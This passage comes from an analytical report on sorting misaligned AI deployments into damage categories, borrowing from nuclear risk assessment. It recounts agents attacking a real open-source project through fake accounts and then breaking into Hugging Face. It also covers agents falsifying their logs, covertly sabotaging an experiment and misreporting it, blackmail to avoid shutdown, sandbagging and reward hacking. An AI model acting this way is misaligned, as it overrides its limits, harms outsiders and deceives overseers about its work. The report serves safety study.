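Damage to public debate fits the method even less well. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. If a chatbot tells both sides of a dispute that they are right, part of the harm lies in how the two sides then treat each other, and adding up the effects on each user would leave that out.

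Sycophancy can also reinforce itself. Cheng and colleagues describe a loop in which people prefer agreeable answers, companies train models on those preferences, and the models become more agreeable. Training on the thumbs-up signal in the April 2025 update was probably an example of this loop. An event tree can't easily represent a loop because its paths only run forward.

One workable compromise is to estimate sudden, serious harms within the damage category and report slow harm separately, in units such as the change in social satisfaction per month of use. However, decision-makers might ignore the slow-harm figure because they couldn't add it to the first.

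## What harm follows when a sabotage-prone or power-seeking model is deployed?

The illustrative scheme puts sabotage-prone and power-seeking models in the same damage categories, but there is a good case for separating them. A sabotage-prone model harms what it can already access, while a power-seeking model expands its access, so the harm it could eventually do has no obvious limit.

Suppose a company lets an agent manage its stock records, and corrupted records could cost it at most $1 million. A sabotage-prone agent could ruin the records, but the loss would not exceed that amount. A power-seeking agent might keep the records accurate while using its access to get into the payment system, where it could do $10 million of damage, and then into the systems of the company's bank.

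How much this adds to the expected harm depends on how hard each further step is. If every step multiplies the possible damage by ten, six steps take the agent from $1 million to $1 trillion. With a 20 percent chance of success at each step, the agent has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of completing all six, and that outcome alone adds $64 million to the expected harm. With a 5 percent chance at each step, it adds only about $16,000. The dividing line is 10 percent, where the probability falls as fast as the damage grows.

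These figures are invented, but they illustrate why harm from power-seeking is harder to estimate than harm from sabotage. An analyst can start a sabotage estimate from a list of the systems the agent has access to, while a power-seeking estimate can depend almost entirely on later steps that nobody has observed.

### The attack on a real software project

The best-documented case of a model going beyond its task comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to find protected data inside a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters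 against dangerous cyber activity.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the exercise by permitted means and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and looked for related projects there. It chose one belonging to a developer who had nothing to do with the exercise.

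Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to the project's code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer examined the change and warned that it was malicious. The model replied with reassurances, called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the malicious code again. It kept going until the run reached its length limit. The maintainer never accepted the change.

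AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and stopped every run within about an hour. Its investigations found no resulting real-world harm. AISI still describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

Flaws in the exercise contributed to the unsanctioned behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that some runs had faulty instructions that put the intended solution off limits, and that in seven of ten such runs Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route anyway. But AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

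In its first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic stressed the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October it judged the model more harshly, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

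### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the incident might reflect a factual mistake rather than a dangerous inclination. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the malicious submission.

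An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from that. The AISI researchers took such a summary, removed misleading wording and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. They then let the model continue from the edited summary while another AI system simulated the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm anyone.

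With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section to the summary containing the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. "Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

A false belief therefore explains only part of the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that would let it finish the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was fake because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. The researchers found no equally poor arguments that the maintainer was real.

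They also built 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main consideration in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
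| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it identified no workable way to, so it might behave differently with more access or skill. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs its output correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

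Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they more often recognised that their alignment was being tested.

### Which category does the incident belong to?

AISI's explanation of the motive sounds like reward hacking, since the agent was trying to complete its task and took a route the organisers never intended. The malicious code looks like sabotage because it would have damaged someone else's software. The fake accounts look like power-seeking, as do the repeated attempts in six other runs to guess the evaluation computer's password.

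Another sign of power-seeking is that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so what the first agent gained outlasted its run.

How Mythos 5 is classified makes a large difference. It would share a category with the agent that altered a test for ticket prices if it were treated as a reward hacker with tools. If it were instead treated as a power-seeking model that concealed its conduct while nobody was monitoring it effectively, it would belong in the most severe of the nine illustrative categories.

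Power-seeking is the better fit because a damage category has to predict what could happen next. A stolen account is equally useful to an agent whether it wants the account for its own sake or for a task. Similarly, the label on a reactor's damage state omits the reason a generator failed.

A model that seeks access only to finish a task may stop once it has finished, which would limit the harm. That limit did little good here, because the agent couldn't finish and so had no reason to stop. An analyst should still record that the motive seemed to be tied to the task, since a model with goals of its own would be considerably more dangerous.

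The incident stays in the same category even though it caused no harm. Three Mile Island was still core damage, although the containment building held. In AISI's case, an outside developer and a careful maintainer prevented harm, but another project might not have had them.

### Harm from inside an AI company

Anthropic's risk reports concentrate on models that misuse access they already have, which are harder to notice than models that attack strangers on the internet. An April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview describes how a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of AI safety research.

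Earlier reports in the series named more specific pathways to harm. A model might do poor work on safety research, plant flaws in code, corrupt the data used to train its successors, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. The first three are sabotage. Copying itself is power-seeking, and is the only one of the four that directly removes the company's ability to switch the model off.

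These pathways also show that the harm from sabotage is less firmly limited than the stock-records example implies. The worst harm could come through a successor that the saboteur never controlled, as with a reward hacker that fakes a safety test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to sorting deployments by category. It separates known from unknown misalignment, pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, reversible from irreversible threats, and use inside the company from use by customers.

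Anthropic judges that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It considers catastrophe less likely from customers' use than from internal use. These ratings aren't numerical, so an analyst couldn't multiply them by frequencies as the nuclear method requires.

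The report also treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat, in which a model does slightly worse work than it is capable of across many tasks. Of the types of sabotage, this fits an event tree least well, because there may be no single bad act to find. A research programme would make less progress than it should have, and nobody would know how much progress to expect.

Internal use also needs attention because a company's usual safeguards can be missing in practice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the August report discusses an instance of agents working without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. An analyst who knew only the company's usual safeguards would have recorded monitoring as working.

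In September, after the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty. The rating was still low for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Sabotage and blackmail in simulations

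*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested for covert sabotage with a fictional research project at an AI company. The project's next experiment was meant to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The agent running the experiment had objected on welfare grounds, and the project leader had overruled the objection.

In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that an experiment would have no effect, then reported that the experiment had completed successfully. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked whether the approved file had been used. Without that question, the team would have based later work on an experiment that had not been carried out.

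Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once. Ten other models never intervened covertly in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Open intervention is likely to do much less harm than covert intervention, because a team that knows about an unauthorised change can quickly reverse it.

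Each model had only 20 runs, so a model that showed no covert sabotage could still have a true rate of up to about 16 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they tuned the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The project follows *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 set of experiments by the same group on what models would do to avoid being replaced or to pursue a conflicting goal. In the best-known scenario, an agent handling a fictional company's email learns that an executive intends to shut it down and is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair, including Claude Opus 4 in 96 percent of runs in one version. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and actions that would have led to someone's death.

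Blackmail to prevent a shutdown counts as power-seeking because it is a form of resistance to correction, while the altered experiment is sabotage. The 2025 results are out of date as a description of current models. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

### Carlsmith's chain

None of these experiments reaches the later stages of power-seeking, in which a model acquires so much power that people can't take it back. Analysts have only arguments about those stages. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the most developed one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

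The first three steps are conditions for disaster. The first is that it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation (65 percent). The second is that people have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 percent). The third is that building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).

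The other three steps describe what happens after deployment, which makes them a candidate for the downstream part of a power-seeking category:

| Step | Carlsmith's 2021 probability |
|---|---|
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

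Multiplied together, they give the chance of catastrophe once the first three conditions hold:

0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25

All six steps together come to about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised that overall figure to more than 10 percent. He gave the revision as a single number for the whole chain, so we can't tell from it how much the last three steps changed. Their product would stay at 25 percent if the increase came entirely from the first three steps, and would rise to at least 48 percent if it came entirely from the last three.

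Carlsmith's 25 percent chance of catastrophe covers everything that happens in a world where power-seeking systems exist, and many companies might deploy them. Entering it in a conditional probability table as the chance that one such deployment ends in catastrophe would be a serious mistake. If 1,000 equally dangerous deployments each had an independent chance of causing the catastrophe, that chance would be only about 0.03 percent per deployment. Even this conversion is rough, because copies of one model would hardly be independent.

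The figure also applies only to systems with the capabilities Carlsmith describes. An office assistant that keeps restoring its administrator rights may be seeking power without being able to do much with it.

### Is a trillion dollars of damage a useful halfway point?

Some critics consider the trillion-dollar step unnatural. A system capable of taking control from humanity might avoid doing visible damage beforehand, since damage would prompt people to stop it. The first trillion dollars of harm could then occur as part of the takeover. Carlsmith's chain would still be logically valid, but the step would give no warning, and estimating what comes before and after it separately would make little sense.

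Many weaker systems could also each grab money or computing power and together do a trillion dollars of damage without coming any closer to control over humanity. Most of that damage might be poor evidence of how likely AI systems are to gain such control.

Core damage works as a surrogate because a reactor cannot release most of its radioactive material until its fuel overheats. A power-seeking model does not have to cause a particular dollar amount of damage before it can cause greater harm. On Stix and colleagues' loss-of-control scale, a trillion dollars falls somewhere inside the middle grade, not at a boundary between grades.

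A more natural halfway point might be when nobody can withdraw the model any longer, for instance because it controls copies or resources that its developer can't reach. This is an illustration, and no one has estimated its probability. Reaching that point would at least change what people can do next, and evaluators can test parts of it, such as whether a model tries to copy itself. Financial losses are easier to compare across accidents, so an analyst could reasonably keep the trillion dollars as a measure of severity but not as the halfway point.

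People who multiply a long chain of probabilities, such as Carlsmith's six, can easily underestimate the risk, because they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened and can miss routes that skip a step. They can also overestimate it if they accept a doubtful premise and build on it. For sorting damage into categories, the order of Carlsmith's questions is probably more useful than the numbers.

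### Reversibility, warning time and data

Companies can undo most sabotage the way they undo other software faults, by restoring an earlier version. But the damage may be irreversible if the agent could reach, for example, records without a backup or a medical device in use. An analyst can look for such access in advance and treat damage to those systems as the worst case.

Power-seeking is easiest to reverse at the beginning, when a fix such as cancelling an agent's new password takes a minute. A sabotaged system doesn't usually resist repair, but a power-seeking agent may gain the means to resist correction each time it succeeds, so a response that works early may fail later.

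The two also differ in how much warning they give. Covert sabotage may give none until something fails. In separate tests, UK AISI looked at runs in which a model's history already contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on with it. Claude Mythos Preview privately reasoned about the sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65 percent of such runs, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two older Claude models.

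Power-seeking can leave earlier traces, because a model has to ask for, guess or take something it doesn't have. Staff might notice a strange account or a request for permissions long before any damage. AISI's team noticed unusual traffic, but only after the agents had been active for up to three days. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks were less common when models recognised the harm early, but models almost never stopped an attack once it had begun. A warning is therefore useful mainly if someone can act on it quickly. A sufficiently capable model might wait until it was likely to succeed, and so give no warning.

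Data is scarce on the harm from both sabotage and power-seeking, but analysts of sabotage can draw on more data from similar losses. Companies already know what it costs to lose a database or ship faulty software, and the cost is often about the same whether an employee or an AI model caused the loss. They don't know how often deployed models sabotage their work.

The early steps of power-seeking are just becoming measurable. After its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. This is useful evidence that such conduct was rare in those transcripts, but it covers only the early steps. There are no cases of a model permanently taking power from people, so transcripts cannot provide data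 on the most severe categories of harm, however many are reviewed.

### Do tests reveal a real inclination?

Sceptics doubt that any of these results show much about what models are inclined to do. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals and relied too heavily on anecdotes, and that AI researchers risk doing the same.

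The experiments give this criticism some support. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct, and adjusted the details until the models misbehaved. A model that blackmails a fictional executive may be continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event. AISI concedes that its choices partly enabled the July incident. It told an agent to attack something, gave it a very hard problem and removed the usual filters.

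Models may not engage in sabotage in more ordinary settings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed instance of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in the research.

The July incident is also the strongest evidence against the sceptics' view, because the maintainer and the project were real. The malicious code would have been just as harmful if the model had sincerely believed everyone involved was imaginary. The replays further weaken the excuse that it believed this, since Mythos 5 continued after it had enough information to tell that they were real.

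Developers also can't count on a model to recognize a real deployment. In 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, OpenAI found signs that models had identified the situation as a possible simulation, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. At that rate, a company that gave its agents a million tasks could expect about 7,600 in which the agent might treat real people as part of an exercise.

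At least one case has occurred outside testing. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was a small attempt at influence, and it required no unusual capability.

The sceptics have a stronger case about rates. Mythos 5's 60 percent attack rate comes from 100 scenarios that AISI designed to resemble a known failure, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from an agent that books meetings. Tests like these can show that a model is capable of the conduct and what tends to provoke it. An analyst could use them to decide that a deployment needs a power-seeking category but, as with reward hacking, would have to measure how often the conduct occurs in the model's ordinary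 work.

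## Do the types of misalignment stay separate?

Experiments since 2025 have shown that training can produce several types of misalignment at once, although not reliably. If an analyst classifies a model only by its reward hacking, and the model is also likely to resist correction or sabotage its users' work, its damage category will understate the harm.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on programs with security holes. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on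 a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

Betley and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on secure code. It did not become misaligned, so the misalignment depended on the security holes and not just the extra training. The size of the effect is less certain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

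Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, and deception rose most, by 23 percentage points. In each of two runs, they trained one version of each open-weight model on secure code and another on insecure code, and counted only the difference between the two versions. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs. Another replication, by Dickson, found misalignment in well under 1 percent of answers, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

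These failures to replicate offer limited reassurance. Dickson's models had at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the two open models that consistently became misaligned were the only ones in their family groups with both more than 200 billion parameters and prior training as assistants. An analyst assessing one of the largest models shouldn't rely on results from small ones.

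### From reward hacking to power-seeking

Experiments that start from reward hacking are more useful here than those that start from insecure code, because writing insecure code isn't one of the four types in the illustrative scheme. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, and the models still became more broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen3 models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that had learned to reward hack but still scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment. However, a feature inside the model that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active.

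Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) trained models on programming problems with exploitable tests. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to exploit the tests went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

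Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave the model 103 programming problems with tests they had made incorrect, as in *ImpossibleBench*, along with hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers then scored each model on ten measures of misalignment, two of which come from scenarios that test for power-seeking. In one scenario, the model is a trading assistant at an investment firm. It learns that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules, and it can invent a violation. In the other, it can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misalignment.

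| Training | Learned to cheat | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tests | Yes | Clear increase; scores of 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Tests with the loopholes closed | No | No such increase |
| Exploitable tests, with a prompt saying that cheating is acceptable | Yes | About the same as models that never cheated |
| Documents defending reward hacking, then exploitable tests | Yes | Largest increase; scores of 0.37 to 0.55 |

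The illustrative scheme would classify a model from the first row as a reward hacker, but that model is also more likely to frame a colleague or blackmail someone. These models cheated far more often than most models do in ordinary work, and nobody knows whether a model that cheats on 1 percent of its tasks changes in the same way.

### Breaking the link

The prompt in the third row is an example of inoculation prompting. Researchers use it during training to tell the model that its only goal is to pass the tests and that reward hacking counts as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to other misconduct. Of the countermeasures in Anthropic's 2025 study, this one prevented that spread most reliably.

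Jose and Stastny hoped to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this idea and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect it.

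Inoculation doesn't always work either. Golechha and colleagues, whose tests Jose and Stastny borrowed, found no measurable benefit from it in their own models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work in which three mitigations reduced misalignment, but certain prompts, including harmless ones, still triggered some of it. Such a model might look like a plain reward hacker in most conversations but show more serious misalignment in a few.

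Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping training earlier. In their experiments, models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, they could stop in time and keep at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. Under adversarial prompts, however, one model whose training they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version.

### Traits that stay narrow

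Emergent misalignment takes different forms in different models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it, and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including sycophancy, deception and discrimination. Models with similar overall rates of misconduct often differed greatly in which kinds they showed. Domingues and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on incorrect advice mostly gave harmful recommendations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

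The control models make Domingues and colleagues' result fairly convincing. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained a second model on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misconduct. But they trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between profiles could be due to chance. Also, only one of their eight behaviours, sycophancy, matches a type in the illustrative scheme.

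Good behaviour learned in one situation can also carry over only weakly to others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing others for crimes in fictional scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent.

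However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An analyst would have been wrong to move it out of a power-seeking category because it had stopped blackmailing people.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results with a different dataset, made up of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. They needed only about a twenty-eighth as much of this data to match their best result from training on cases like those in the test, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's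 character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The reasons a model associates with a behaviour seem to matter in several of these experiments. A prompt that made cheating acceptable stopped it from spreading into other misconduct, and explanations improved conduct more than examples alone did. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had read beforehand. But Jose and Stastny's documents failed, which shows that developers can't yet reliably choose the reasons a model learns.

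Finding one type of misalignment is therefore weak evidence about whether the others are present. An analyst sorting deployments into damage categories who finds reward hacking has to test separately for power-seeking, rather than assume it is present or absent.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did.

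Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On July 8 one agent used the store to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually joined and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. This simple cheat would have worked, because OpenAI hadn't switched on any automated check of how they got the flag. But they mistakenly believed that a scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they didn't think the cheat would be enough.

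The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Some tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version. Others learned to make their records show one command while they ran another, and METR found altered records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

On July 10 an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. The agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs there. By the afternoon of July 11, they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

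Most of the leading agents stopped running early on July 12, apparently because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Sorting by motive or by conduct

These agents are reward hackers if an analyst sorts them by motive. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. The agents also rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

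An analyst who sorts by conduct would call them power-seeking, because they used credentials that weren't theirs, took over servers at another company and gained administrator rights over OpenAI's software store. They also concealed some of what they did, and nobody stopped them in time. That puts them in the most severe of the nine illustrative categories. Sorting by motive would instead put them with the coding agent that rewrote a test for ticket prices.

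Even the motive isn't entirely clear. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is odd behavior for a reward hacker. Many of these agents had little chance of a good score anyway, but METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers".

Motives also take a lot of work to establish. OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder, but METR concluded that they had done so more to understand the scorer. To reach that conclusion, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read the agents' private reasoning with the help of AI, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Hugging Face could see the attack without such an investigation.

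The attack is better categorized by what the model did than by why, for the same reason as Mythos 5's attack on a software project. Motive is more useful for predicting how often such attacks will happen. If impossible tasks and uncertainty about scoring set off the attack, a company that removes both should see fewer attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes break-ins by the company's own models partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, so knowing the motive might help predict break-ins too.

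### What overlap does to an estimate

Suppose a company knows of 100 misaligned deployments. The losses below are invented.

| What the model does | Deployments | Yearly loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reward hacks | 70 | $10,000 | $0.7 million |
| Only seeks power | 10 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Does both | 20 | $510,000 | $10.2 million |
| All | 100 | | $15.9 million |

Adding the losses from the 90 deployments that reward hack to those from the 30 that seek power gives $26.1 million, which is too high because the 20 deployments that do both are counted twice. An analyst could correct this by counting only losses from reward hacking in the first group and only losses from power seeking in the second. That is hard to do when a loss has both causes, such as when an agent fakes a security test to get administrator rights.

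Overlap also means that the types' frequencies are correlated. Suppose 10 percent of new models reward hack and 10 percent seek power. If the two were independent, 1 percent of models would do both, but if half of all reward hackers also sought power, 5 percent would. This matters most when the two together do more damage than they would add up to separately, as they might if a model could falsify the tests meant to catch it seeking power.

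Correlation between the types also affects a safeguard's value. Closing loopholes in training tasks might reduce both types, so an analyst who counted only the drop in reward hacking would undervalue it. Inoculation prompting might prevent much of the harm without reducing reward hacking.

The Hugging Face attack raises the same problem at the level of single agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was an internal prototype not intended for release, and Greenblatt attributes about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst could count two models, 700 agents or one incident. Counting 700 independent cases would make such attacks look common, even though the agents had joined a single campaign and copied each other's methods.

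A deployment can move from one category to another. Agents that began by honestly attempting a task were attacking another company within days. Further training can also change a model between releases. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, a model was still aligned after 8 of 40 training steps and clearly misaligned later, so a test at step 8 would have miscategorized the final version.

### Three ways to handle mixed cases

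The simplest fix is to assign each deployment to the most severe type it has shown. In the example, the 20 mixed deployments would join the 10 power-seeking ones. No deployment would be counted twice, and the scheme would still have nine categories.

The drawback is that the estimate can leave out the milder harm. If the analyst used the $500,000 loss for all 30 deployments, the estimate would miss only $200,000 of faulty work. But if the milder type were sycophancy in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the estimate could miss more harm than it counted.

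This rule also penalises careful testing. A model that seeks power in 1 percent of test scenarios has an 18 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 tests, and a 95 percent chance in 300. With enough tests, almost every model would end up in the worst category. Analysts would need to set a minimum rate for a behaviour to count, though even a low rate of a catastrophic behaviour might matter.

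Adding mixed categories would preserve more information. The 20 deployments would have their own category, with a harm estimate that could account for combinations that are worse than their parts. But four types can occur alone or together in 15 ways, so the scheme's 288 combinations of attributes would grow to 1,080. Most would have no recorded cases, so analysts would be guessing the harm for each.

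The third repair is to let deployments move between categories with some probability. If a reward-hacking deployment had a 2 percent chance each month of becoming power-seeking, about 22 percent would do so within a year. Nuclear analysts do something similar for accidents that turn into a containment bypass partway through.

Including transitions between types would show the benefit of a safeguard like inoculation prompting, which acts on the link between them. But it would require probabilities that nobody has, 12 for movement among four types or 72 for movement among nine categories. The experiments above measure what happens when researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave, not how often a deployed model changes by itself. A fixed monthly probability would also ignore the circumstances that matter most, such as whether an agent has been given an impossible task.

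For a first attempt, the most-severe-type rule with a minimum rate seems best, provided that analysts also record the milder types and estimate their harm separately. It would also help to add a single mixed category for models that both reward hack and seek power, since the training experiments and the Hugging Face attack both suggest that the two can occur together. Analysts could try a few invented transition probabilities to see whether the answer changes much. If it does, measuring the link between types should come before refining the categories further.

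## How would the categories feed an estimate of harm?

Reactor analysts estimate how often an outcome happens by multiplying the frequency of each damage state by the chance that it leads to that outcome, as in the Surry table. An analyst of AI deployments could do the same with damage categories, then estimate how much harm each outcome would cause.

### The formula

expected harm = F × Σᵢ [ sᵢ × Σⱼ P(j|i) × Cⱼ ]

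- F is the number of misaligned deployments expected in a year.
- sᵢ is the share of those deployments in damage category i.
- P(j|i) is the chance that a deployment in category i ends in outcome j.
- Cⱼ is the cost of outcome j.

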